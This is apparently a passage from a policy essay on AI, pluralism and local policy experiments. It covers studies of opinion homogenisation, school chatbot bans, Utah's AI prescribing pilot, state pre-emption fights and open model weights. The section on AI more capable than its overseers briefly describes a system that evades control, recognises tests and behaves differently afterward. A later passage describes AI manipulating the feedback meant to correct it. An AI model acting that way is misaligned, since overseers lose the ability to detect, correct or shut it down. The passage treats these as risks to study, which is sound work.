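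Yet models can differ greatly in how they give advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions, then asked each for advice while posing as a user who already leaned one way. On public policy, three models mostly supported whatever the user thought, one pushed its own choice, and two usually gave no verdict. All six pushed their own choice hardest on moral questions. In hypothetical cases, 85 per cent of the replies that argued against the user's position did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

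An AI model that agrees with everyone leaves communities as far apart as they were, but does little to help them notice their mistakes. A model that promotes one view to all its users makes their opinions more alike. Even a neutral model may do this. In the simulation in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral model pulled the opinions of like-minded groups towards the middle, and models adapted to each user's profile had the strongest effect.

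*Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of ideas in these conversations fell suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, but it rose in other periods, so the analysis only partly supports the fear of a steady decline.

Language models clearly can make ideas and writing more alike, and they probably make opinions somewhat more alike too. None of these studies measured whether communities adopt more similar laws or customs as a result. A town could describe its schools in the same phrases as every other town and still run them differently. But the ideas people hear affect which experiments they think of trying, so a narrower range of ideas could lead to fewer kinds of experiment later.

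### Would several different models be enough?

If AI reduces variety because everyone consults the same system, one remedy might be to have several. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested part of this idea with small language models. They divided a fixed collection of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, trained each copy on its share, and then retrained all of them ten times on their pooled output. After each round they measured how well the models could still predict real text.

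A single model given all the text did best at first but soon deteriorated. A group of four did best over the ten rounds as a whole. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had seen little of the text, but improved in later rounds. With a larger type of model, a group of 16 did best. Starting with different material helped the models more the longer they learned from one another, much as Derex and Boyd's pairs gained from working apart before they exchanged members.

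Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue on similar grounds that varied teams of AI agents would explore more possibilities and be slower to agree on a wrong answer. Their argument is theoretical, and Hodel and West measured text prediction rather than human opinion. Still, both give reason to think that AI need not make ideas uniform.

A market with many AI companies does not guarantee much variety, because their models may be similar. Röttger and colleagues compared Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which come from three companies in two countries, and found no trait that two of the models significantly distorted in opposite directions.

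### A model of people and their assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematics to ask what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represent a person's values as a point in space. Another point represents the values that would serve that person best in present circumstances, and it moves as circumstances change. The assistant keeps a record of the person's values, which is always slightly out of date. Four quantities determine what happens:

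- *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards the values in its record. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", but it measures influence.
- *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its record.
- *w* is how quickly the person learns from experience which values work best.
- *v* is how fast the best values change.

If the best values move steadily in one direction, the person eventually follows at the same speed but some distance behind. The assistant's record trails the person by *v*/*λ*, so the assistant pulls the person backwards with a force of *αv*/*λ*. To keep up, the person's own learning must overcome this pull and still supply the speed *v*. The learning force is *w* times the lag, which gives:

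*w* × lag = *v* + *αv*/*λ*, so lag = *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

Tomašev and colleagues set *α* and *λ* to 0.1, *w* to 0.05 and *v* to 0.002 per step by default. These values give a lag of 40 × 0.002, or 0.08. Without the assistant's influence, the lag would be 20 × 0.002, or 0.04.

The same equations show how people recover from a sudden change in circumstances. This table gives both results for several settings:

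| Setting | Lag behind steady change | Steps for the gap left by a sudden change to halve, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No AI influence (*α* = 0) | 0.04 | about 14 |
| Default (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1) | 0.08 | about 32 |
| Stronger influence (*α* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.1) | 0.24 | about 89 |
| Default influence, immediate updating (*λ* = 1) | 0.044 | about 15 |

An assistant that immediately updates its record of a person's values does almost no harm, because it doesn't pull the person back toward old ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn of lock-in, but in their basic model people always recover eventually if circumstances stop changing. Strong influence can make recovery take several times as long, which is serious but not permanent.

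The danger grows if people also learn about the world through their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues model this by having part of what a person learns come from the assistant's record instead of from experience. If half comes from the record, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and as the share approaches 100%, the lag grows without limit.

### Two groups with different best values

Tomašev and colleagues also consider two linked groups in unchanging circumstances. The best values for one group are at +1 and for the other at −1. Each group learns from its own experience with strength *w*, and contact draws it towards the other group with strength *s*. Suppose the groups settle at +*x* and −*x*. Experience pulls the first group outwards with a force of *w*(1 − *x*), and contact pulls it inwards with a force of 2*sx*, because the other group is 2*x* away. The forces balance when *x*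 = *w*/(*w* + 2*s*). If *s* equals *w*, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. The difference between them is then about 0.67, compared with 2 if they had no contact.

Personal assistants don't affect this result, because when circumstances stay the same, each assistant's record comes to match its user and stops pulling on them. AI adds to the convergence only if the assistants also promote values chosen by their developer. If those values are at 0 and their effective pull on each user is as strong as independent learning, the groups settle at +0.25 and −0.25. With the same pull, even groups with no contact would settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

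The same equations suggest that different models would help if each group's assistant had built-in values that matched the group's own best values. With the same pull as before, the linked groups would then settle at +0.5 and −0.5, further apart than with no developer's influence. Current models seem a long way from this. Tomašev and colleagues cite a survey of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the answers of the language models tested.

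These numbers illustrate how the forces interact and are not forecasts. Tomašev and colleagues chose the settings instead of estimating them from data. They assume that everyone has an assistant, all users and assistants respond the same way, and nobody is born or dies. They also assume that influence works smoothly, though people sometimes hold their own view more strongly after meeting an opposing one.

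The model's most important assumption is that each group has a known best set of values and that experience draws people towards it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that changing circumstances may reward something harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, in which case an assistant that held people to their older values would protect them. The assumption also removes the main reason for communities to compare their results, which is that real communities can be wrong about what suits them, as the kibbutz founders were about communal sleeping. In the model, a group learns what suits it from its own circumstances, so the other group can only mislead it.

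## Which choices about AI can be tried in one place first?

A school district can ban chatbots while the next district allows them, but nobody can release a computer virus in only one town. Most choices about AI lie somewhere between these two. Communities can learn most from a local trial when four conditions hold:

1. The effects stay mostly within the community that runs the trial.
2. The community can reverse its choice.
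3. The results appear in time for other communities to use them.
4. Competition does not force others to follow before they have seen the results.

Barrett wanted containment and reversibility mainly to protect people, but containment also helps keep comparisons between places accurate. Suppose an AI tutor raises test scores by 10 points in the town that adopts it and by 4 points in the neighboring town, because children share it with their cousins there. A researcher who compares the two towns will find a gain of only 6 points.

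Trials of AI policies are harder to time than trials of most laws because the technology changes while people wait for results. The wait may be no longer than usual, but a careful five-year study of a chatbot may describe a product that went out of use after the first year.

Competition can remove the comparison group. If a country bans its accountants from using AI and foreign firms then charge a third less, the country may lift the ban within a year, even if the ban was improving the accounts.

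### Chatbots at school

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

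The districts had little good research to rely on. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

School bans on chatbots meet the four conditions fairly well. A district can lift its ban, the effects fall mainly on its own pupils, and few families will move to another city because of one. Test scores come out every year, though it will take much longer to learn whether children who wrote their own essays at 12 write better at 20. The bans are less reversible for the children, who go through each grade only once.

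It may still be hard to learn much from these bans. Pupils can use AI at home, so the bans test the effect of using less AI rather than none, and how much less will vary from family to family. Los Angeles's moratorium covers high-school students and New York's ban does not, so researchers can learn a little by checking whether high-school results in the two cities begin to diverge. But the cities differ in many other ways, and a district would learn more if it started its ban a year earlier in a randomly chosen half of its schools.

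The Stanford review also suggests that a blanket ban may test the wrong thing. If the benefit depends on how students use AI, a ban removes explanations as well as ready-made essays. A district that allowed AI only for practice exercises would test directly whether the type of use matters.

### Prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, which is an easier task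 because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

This is close to an ideal local trial. The treatments affect almost nobody except the patient, the state can stop the trial at any time, and most results should appear within weeks or months. Other states don't have to follow, though companies may press them to.

The thresholds of 100 and 500 patients suit mild treatments. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious problem, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39 per cent chance of appearing among the first 500. A test on 500 patients is therefore acceptable for acne creams, but far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

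The initial approval stage is especially useful because physicians can count the system's mistakes before they reach patients. They would learn more if they also reviewed other doctors' prescriptions, without knowing which came from the system, because its error rate means little without the doctors' rate for comparison. Even then, good results would apply only to people willing to let software treat their acne. Another state could reasonably copy Utah's stages for a different drug, but it would have to run its own trial to find out whether the prescriptions were safe.

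### Australia's social media ban

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and other governments watched it closely. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have since moved to advance similar laws. The article appeared on 25 June 2026, the day the University of Newcastle in Australia announced the results of one of the first evaluations, so all six countries had acted before those results were available. Australia had usefully shown them that a government could pass such a law, but they had not yet seen whether it helped children.

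The evaluation surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and again three months after it began. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, often just a request to state their age, and between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and did not change among those aged 12 and 13.

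The trial has therefore revealed more about age checks than about childhood without social media. Suppose leaving social media would raise a child's well-being by 10 points on some scale. If no more than 15 per cent of children leave, average well-being can rise by at most 1.5 points, which a small study would easily miss. Other countries might then wrongly conclude that social media does no harm. The benefit may also depend on everybody leaving together, since a child who leaves alone may lose touch with friends. A national ban could test this only if it were enforced.

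Parents might also worry that children would turn from social media to AI chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported no statistically significant change in chatbot use.

The Australian government now wants to enforce its teen social media ban more strictly (Stanciuc, *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026). Stricter enforcement would make the ban a better test of life without social media, but researchers would have to treat it as a new experiment. Experts quoted in Pandey's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (2026) say people should judge the policy over years because it aims to shape future habits. The most informative group may be children who were 10 when the ban began and have no accounts to give up. They will turn 13 around 2028.

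The six countries can still use what Australia has learned. They were advancing laws, and a government that is still drafting one can require stronger age checks than asking children to type in their age. If their final laws differ from Australia's for that reason, they will have learned something from its experience after all.

### Should American states be allowed to experiment?

Utah could run its trial because no federal law prevented it. For more than a year, federal policymakers have argued over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), trace most of the attempts at pre-emption, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers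 the draft bill of June 2026.

| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | President Trump signed it |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
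| June 2026 | Three-year pre-emption of state laws on AI development | Two members of the House, one from each party, released a draft |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal law | The commission asked for public comment |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill to stop states from placing certain new duties on AI developers | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand |

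As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Democrats will control the House from January. Lori Trahan has published a summary of her revised bill but not the full text.

States have kept legislating on AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislators, including Republicans, introduced even more in 2026.

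Supporters of state AI laws make Brandeis's argument that states can serve as policy laboratories. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, says states can act quickly and are close to local needs. He points out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter rules in Europe. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent legislatures working in parallel will try ideas that a single regulator never would. He still wants Congress to set minimum rules for dangers that cross borders.

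Opponents say that differing state laws are expensive and that some govern people outside the state that passed them. In the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that companies, especially new ones, would face 50 different sets of rules. CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is mostly a growth forecast, and it depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

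The complaint about reach is more serious. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in congressional testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025) that states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two large ones effectively set the rules for everybody. A company that trains one model for the whole country may find it easiest to follow California's rules everywhere. People in Ohio then live under rules they had no vote on, and researchers can no longer use Ohio to see what happens without them.

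These two complaints cannot both apply fully to the same rule. If California dictates what companies do in every state, they do not face 50 different sets of rules. The patchwork costs money, but it is better for learning because it allows comparisons between states. When one state's rule applies everywhere, almost no comparison is possible within the country.

The effects of some AI rules stay mostly within one state, which suggests dividing regulation between the states and the federal government. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites an economic theory that the most local government able to manage an issue should govern it, provided that government also bears the effects of its decisions. States come close to meeting that condition when they regulate how schools, clinics or the police use AI, but fall much further short when they regulate how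 companies build models. Thierer would also leave schools, policing and elections largely to the states, so the two sides disagree less about uses of AI than their slogans suggest.

The FRONTIER Act makes a similar division. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning independent audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy.

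### What states have learned so far

US states have so far produced little evidence about how AI laws work. Colorado passed the broadest state law in 2024, requiring developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters. Fu and Phillips-Robins give its starting date as 30 June 2026. But on 14 May 2026, while lawsuits against it were pending, the governor signed a narrower replacement. Because the original never took effect, its results can't be used to test either its supporters' belief that it would have reduced discrimination or its critics' belief that it would have driven companies away.

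California and New York passed laws requiring developers of large AI models to plan against catastrophes. The next year, Illinois legislators borrowed from those laws and added a requirement for independent audits. They may have improved on the earlier laws, but there had been little time to see how those worked. A law meant to prevent rare disasters is also hard to judge by its results, because several years would probably pass without a disaster even if there were no law. States can learn sooner whether companies file useful reports and how much the audits cost.

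Car emissions rules offer a precedent for keeping some variety. California set the first American limits in the early 1960s, and when other states began to consider their own, manufacturers asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California alone apply for an exemption, which made it possible to compare two standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that the industry came to accept two standards but no more.

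Trahan's revised bill would set a floor, so states could be stricter than the federal government but not more lenient. Critics in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the June draft would have imposed a ceiling. A floor allows more experiments than a ceiling that bars stricter rules, but it prevents states from testing whether looser rules would work as well. Somebody must also decide which laws are stricter. A state that required more audits but fewer incident reports could plausibly claim to be either stricter or more lenient.

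A three-year pause on state AI laws would be easier to reverse than a permanent ban. But when the pause ended, Congress would have little new evidence from the states to help it decide what to do next.

### Publishing a model's weights

Some choices about AI fail the conditions so badly that no state or country can just try them and see what happens. One is publishing the weights (the numbers set during training) of a very capable model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, change it and pass it on.

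The main problem is that the choice can't be undone once people have their own copies of a model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days at a time after a full one. A suspension could shut down a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it couldn't recall copies from thousands of private machines. Those machines may be anywhere, so the trial can't be contained in one place either.

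A developer can still try part of the choice first by offering the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. This shows how people behave when the developer can stop them, but they may behave quite differently with their own copy. So the developer can also give hired testers a copy on secure machines and ask them to remove its safeguards. The testers can find out what an attacker could do, but not how many people would try.

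Delaying the publication of a model's weights postpones benefits, because published weights let researchers and small companies adapt the model cheaply. Suppose a year of testing postpones benefits worth 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a danger that would have done harm worth 50. On average, the delay prevents harm worth 2.5, more than the benefits it postpones. But if a rival will publish an equally capable model next month, the danger will arrive anyway, so the delay prevents very little harm and competition has undermined the partial trial as well.

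### Building AI more capable than its overseers

A company may not be able to confine a test to one laboratory if the AI system is more capable than the people supervising it. If the system can find weaknesses in its restrictions that they have missed, its effects may spread beyond the laboratory, and they may be unable to shut it down. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

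Good behaviour during such a trial would be weak evidence, because a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently later. A company that stops for two years to study its results may also lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't.

Moving forward in small steps helps, as long as people can recover from a bad one. If each increase in capability has a 99 per cent chance of going safely, the chance that 50 in a row go safely is about 61 per cent. Developers can learn from small failures and improve those odds. But a 39 per cent risk is far too high if a single failure could be irreversible, and billions of people who never agreed to the experiment would bear that risk too.

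Safer trials copy the problem on a smaller scale. Researchers can have a weak model supervise a stronger one on tasks that human experts can still check, and see which errors the weak model misses. They can also build systems that exceed people at only one narrow task, such as a chess program that beats every human player but cannot stop its owner from switching it off. Either kind of trial could show that a method already fails on easier tasks, but success would not show that the method will work when no human can check the answers.

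Outside inspection can help people learn the results of larger steps sooner. The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to give independent assessors continuing access, and an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government. This helps only if the assessors can recognise the danger, which becomes harder as AI systems become more capable than the assessors.

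### Granting AI systems legal rights

Much as with ordinary legislation, one state could grant AI systems legal rights while its neighbours refused, but the effects might not stay there. AI systems can operate across borders, so if the state let them own property and make contracts, they could do business with people everywhere. Companies might also move their systems there to shift liability for damage onto software with no money. Competition for these companies might then push other states to offer similar terms.

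Rights for AI systems are also hard to take back. A legislature can repeal a tax without wronging anyone, but removing AI systems' rights could be a serious injustice if the systems have interests that matter morally. Even if they don't, their owners may have built businesses that depend on those rights and will fight to keep them.

It is unclear what results would settle the question, at least in time for other states to use them. A state could measure the effect on contracts, lawsuits and investment, but none of these would show whether an AI system can be harmed. Asking the system is not much better, since its developers have a stake in the answer and can train it to say that it suffers or that it is content. This makes its answers even less reliable than those of people with adaptive preferences.

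Refusing all protection is also risky, because if the systems can suffer, a long wait could do great harm. A state could begin with duties on people, such as a ban on deliberately tormenting an AI system for entertainment. People would lose little from the ban if the systems turned out to feel nothing. A state could also allow a few systems to hold small sums of money through a human trustee for five years, with the end date set in law from the start. It would learn how courts and businesses cope, and nobody would lose a right they had expected to keep when the trial ended.

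Voting rights for AI systems cannot be tried in this way. In a state with three million voters, a company that ran four million copies of an AI system would control a majority at the first election, and the copies could then vote against ending the trial.

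## Could parallel experiments be protected during rapid AI-driven change?

Even when a choice about AI is suited to a local trial, the trial can happen only if some community is free to differ from others and can stay different until the results appear. Four proposals describe how a society could arrange this.

The philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a "framework for utopia". He thought no single kind of society could be best for everyone, so he imagined many communities that people could found, join and leave. The state around them would do little except prevent force, theft and fraud. A community could be communist or strictly religious, and could restrict its members in ways the state could not.

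The political theorist Chandran Kukathas compares a free society to an archipelago, with separate communities as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. The communities need not be liberal. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser 2023) quotes his view that people's basic interest is in "not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant", rather than in choosing their ends.

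The philosopher William MacAskill wants a "morally exploratory" world that keeps its options open so that its moral views can improve. According to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of his 2022 book, this would involve free speech, "fairly free migration" and perhaps charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws.

The fourth proposal is to let each community shape the AI it uses, within limits that the wider society sets. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, which compares society to a patchwork of communities that will go on disagreeing.

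| Proposal | Who enforces the boundaries | Who may leave | How results travel | What stops one community from dominating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | A minimal state | Anyone, though children need help | People compare communities and move | The state forbids force, theft and fraud |
| Kukathas's archipelago | A weak state and mutual toleration | Anyone, with no promise of help | No special arrangement | No authority is strong enough to impose its values |
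| MacAskill's exploratory world | National governments | Most people, through fairly free migration | Free speech and migration | Safeguards against a world government or an AI that would fix one set of values |
| The AI patchwork | Users, developers, platforms and regulators | No stated rule | Feedback to AI systems, mainly within each community | Power stays divided among many centres |

### Protecting small communities from large ones

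Nozick's state would stop a community from attacking its neighbours, but not from outgrowing them. Suppose two communities start equally rich. One uses AI freely and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the other restricts it and grows by 2 per cent. After 20 years the first is about 26 times as rich. Without force or fraud, it can buy the second community's land, hire its teachers and pay for most of what its children watch. Taxing the richer community to support the poorer one would help, but Nozick thought such redistribution violated people's rights.

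Kukathas favours a weak state because a government that can rescue any community can also impose its own values on all of them. A weak state is reasonable when the communities are about equally strong, but riskier when one might control far better AI than the rest, because that community could overpower the state as well. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, warned in November 2026 that unconstrained control of powerful enough AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage.

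MacAskill would try to prevent anyone from locking in their values. In another passage that Schliesser quotes, he argues that if everyone can see that nobody will be able to do this, rivals have less reason to race, neglect safety or use force. That is true if they believe it, but a government that suspects its rivals of cheating still has reason to hurry, so the assurance depends on inspections that would reveal a secret attempt.

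Some rules would also have to be permanent to keep everything else open. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, points out that openness is itself a controversial value, which future generations may regret, but still presents it as the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. That seems right, since future generations can close an open society if they choose, but may be unable to undo a closure they inherit.

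Leibo and colleagues think the main danger from power-seeking AI is that one entity or close coalition might gain overwhelming power, so they would divide decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators. A company could still supply one general model and maintain its basic safety limits, while others adapted it for particular communities. This would be much cheaper than building a separate model for every town. But changing those limits could change life in thousands of communities on the same day, so communities would be safer if they could switch to another supplier.

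Leibo and colleagues also ask what happens if AI systems become powerful enough to manipulate the feedback that is supposed to correct them. They answer that societies should design decentralised feedback that becomes stronger under attack. This answer doesn't explain how to build such feedback.

### Who can really leave?

How well the right to leave protects people depends on what leaving costs. Suppose a woman would lose two years' income by leaving her community and expects to live another 20 years. Its leaders could make her worse off than she would be elsewhere by up to a tenth of her income every year, and she would still do better to stay.

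Kukathas asks only that nobody prevent her from going. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected to such views because girls in strict traditional communities often get less schooling, marry younger and learn to think of no other life as possible. The people with the most reason to leave may therefore be the least able to. Money would help with part of this. If 2 per cent of a community's members left each year and the wider society gave each of them a year's income, this would cost about 2 per cent of the community's annual income. The payments would also halve the amount the leaders in the example could take.

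People who leave need somewhere to go, and Nozick expected communities to compete for them. If a community produces 1,000 with you and 980 without you, the other members lose by giving you more than 20. Competition from rival communities keeps them from giving you much less. Communities could stop competing for people if AI does most of the work. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, describes a future in which human labour no longer has economic value. A newcomer would then add nothing to production but would still need housing and medical care. An income that people could take from one community to another would give each community a reason to admit them, but Nozick's minimal state could not tax anyone to provide it.

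Children can't use a right to leave. Nozick thought that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, even though their community may consider it vital that they don't. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the courts had heard from only one of the three children in the case. He pointed out that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one.

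Kukathas's principle gives little guidance about young children, because they do not yet have settled consciences for anyone to violate. AI makes this question more urgent, because a tutor can describe any way of life to a child, but her community can also set it up to avoid the subject. If communities are to customise their AI, one fixed limit should be that a child can ask about life elsewhere and get an honest answer. Some communities will regard even this as an attack on their way of life, and they will be partly right. But without this protection, their children's decision to stay shows very little about whether that way of life is good.

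Adult dissenters need similar protection. A community that customises its AI might have it report members who ask how to leave, and a right to leave is of little use to someone who is afraid to ask about it.

### How results travel

Nozick distinguished designing a good society from filtering out bad ones. In his framework, people try many communities, leave those they dislike and copy parts of those they admire. MacAskill similarly wants people to "vote with their feet". But people may choose a community for its wealth rather than its way of life. If a town is rich because it owns a data centre, people may move there even if its schools are bad.

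Charter cities would produce clearer comparisons if governments chose their sites and rules for that purpose. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) complains that the only political experiment MacAskill mentions approvingly is the charter cities Deng Xiaoping created in China. Those cities are a good example of a contained trial of economic policy, but a central government decided where they would be and what they could try, so they hardly show a community choosing its own way of life.

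In the AI patchwork, each system learns what is appropriate from the approval and disapproval of the people around it. This is a sensible way to teach an AI when a joke is welcome, but it is poorly suited to discovering harmful customs, because people who have adapted to a custom will approve of it, and the AI will then help maintain it. The framework also gives communities no regular way to learn how each other's customs have worked out.

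Leibo and colleagues also largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, and think standards of evidence are as much a product of culture as other norms. Taken strictly, this would mean that two communities could look at the same figures on infant deaths and have no shared way to decide what they show. But Leibo and colleagues accept that better information and discussion can resolve some disagreements. That is enough for communities to start learning from one another about consequences, as the kibbutz parents did about sleep.

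### Should communities ever agree?

Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that ideal reasoners with enough time and information would all agree. They compare people who hold it to astronomers looking for a distant truth, and would rather work like tailors, stitching together the cloth they have. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when their members never agree on values. They also suspect that any attempt to apply a single true morality would become coercive, because it would treat those who disagreed as merely mistaken.

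MacAskill hopes that variety will help people reach better views, but he has come to doubt that most of them will reach the same view. Forethought gives several reasons. People with different values now agree on health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. They may agree much less when technology lets each of them pursue exactly what they value for its own sake. Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. Mill defended the Mormons' freedom to practise polygamy, but the American government pressed them hard to stop, and in 1890 the president of their church announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may move far apart as people reflect more.

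More intelligence would not necessarily help societies learn morally. If there are moral truths, most people may find them too strange to act on, and if there are none, people with different starting points may not reach the same view. Societies also can't rely on the victims of a mistake to point it out. Forethought notes that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and that developers might one day design digital minds that never complain.

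Forethought is more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a future in which ordinary human life goes well, while a few want as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority the others, and both would get nearly everything they want. The essay's arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. These are guesses, but they show how much he thinks may depend on bargaining.

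A compromise can give weight only to views held by someone with power. If one person in 1,000 holds the best moral view, a group of ten people picked at random has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. Bargaining also invites extortion, since someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care make concessions.

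In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) complains that almost nobody has described a good society for the time after AI far surpasses people. He suggests "viatopia", a state from which society could still reach many good futures. *why viatopia is important* quotes him as saying that such a society would have a very low risk of permanent catastrophe and that many moral points of view could flourish in it.

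Experiments in living can still be useful even if people don't agree closely enough to produce a nearly perfect future, which is the test Forethought considers. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness could fail that test by disagreeing about which experiences are happiest. Communities that fail it can still learn from one another that a punishment is cruel or that a way of raising children makes the children miserable.

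### Can a theorist rank futures in advance?

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, thinks MacAskill misunderstands why variety matters. Its *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises his recent theory of "saturationism", on which each additional copy of the same kind of good life adds less value than the one before. He developed the theory to avoid the conclusion that the best possible future consists of trillions of copies of a single ideal life. He imagines all possible experiences laid out on a map, where every life lights up part of the map and the best future lights up the most.

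The Institute agrees that the copies would be a bad future, but objects that a theorist has to draw the map. MacAskill fits the map to his own intuitions and those of his collaborators, so it can only reflect what they already believe. Like Humboldt, the Institute thinks people develop through varied situations, and like Mill, it thinks they discover which lives suit them by living. It adds Popper's argument that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", so nobody can score ways of life that haven't been invented yet.

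Barrett takes a further reason for caution from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. Errors accumulate when theorists describe a society that differs from ours in many ways. If they have a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of ten changes, and their errors are independent, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of being right about all ten.

These arguments count against a complete ranking of futures, but not against every comparison. We don't need tomorrow's knowledge to see that a future in which most people are slaves is worse than one in which nobody is, and the Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others. The Institute is also too confident when it says that answers have standing because they survived public argument. An answer can survive because its critics had no vote or no money. MacAskill's map would be useful if people treated it as Barrett treats proposed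 reforms, as a source of hypotheses about which untried ways of life deserve a trial.

How long a community can expect protection depends partly on why others value variety. Schliesser objects that MacAskill may want a plurality of values without accepting deep moral disagreement, which requires tolerating people who are closed-minded or dislike moral risk. An Amish settlement, for example, does not want to explore other moral views. If outsiders protect it only to learn from it, they will have no reason to continue once they think they have learned enough. Kukathas would still protect it, because forcing its members to live differently would violate their consciences. Small communities would be wise to prefer his reason, and a society that wants to learn from them can offer the same guarantee.

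### Injustice makes experiments less useful

Tolerance of this kind can leave people in oppressive communities, which harms others as well as them. In their chapter on experimentation in an unjust world, Barrett and Buchanan argue that certain injustices can worsen all four problems they identify: poor information, a biased choice of experiments, failure to use the results, and unacceptable risk. Where injustice is severe, experiments may even make a society worse.

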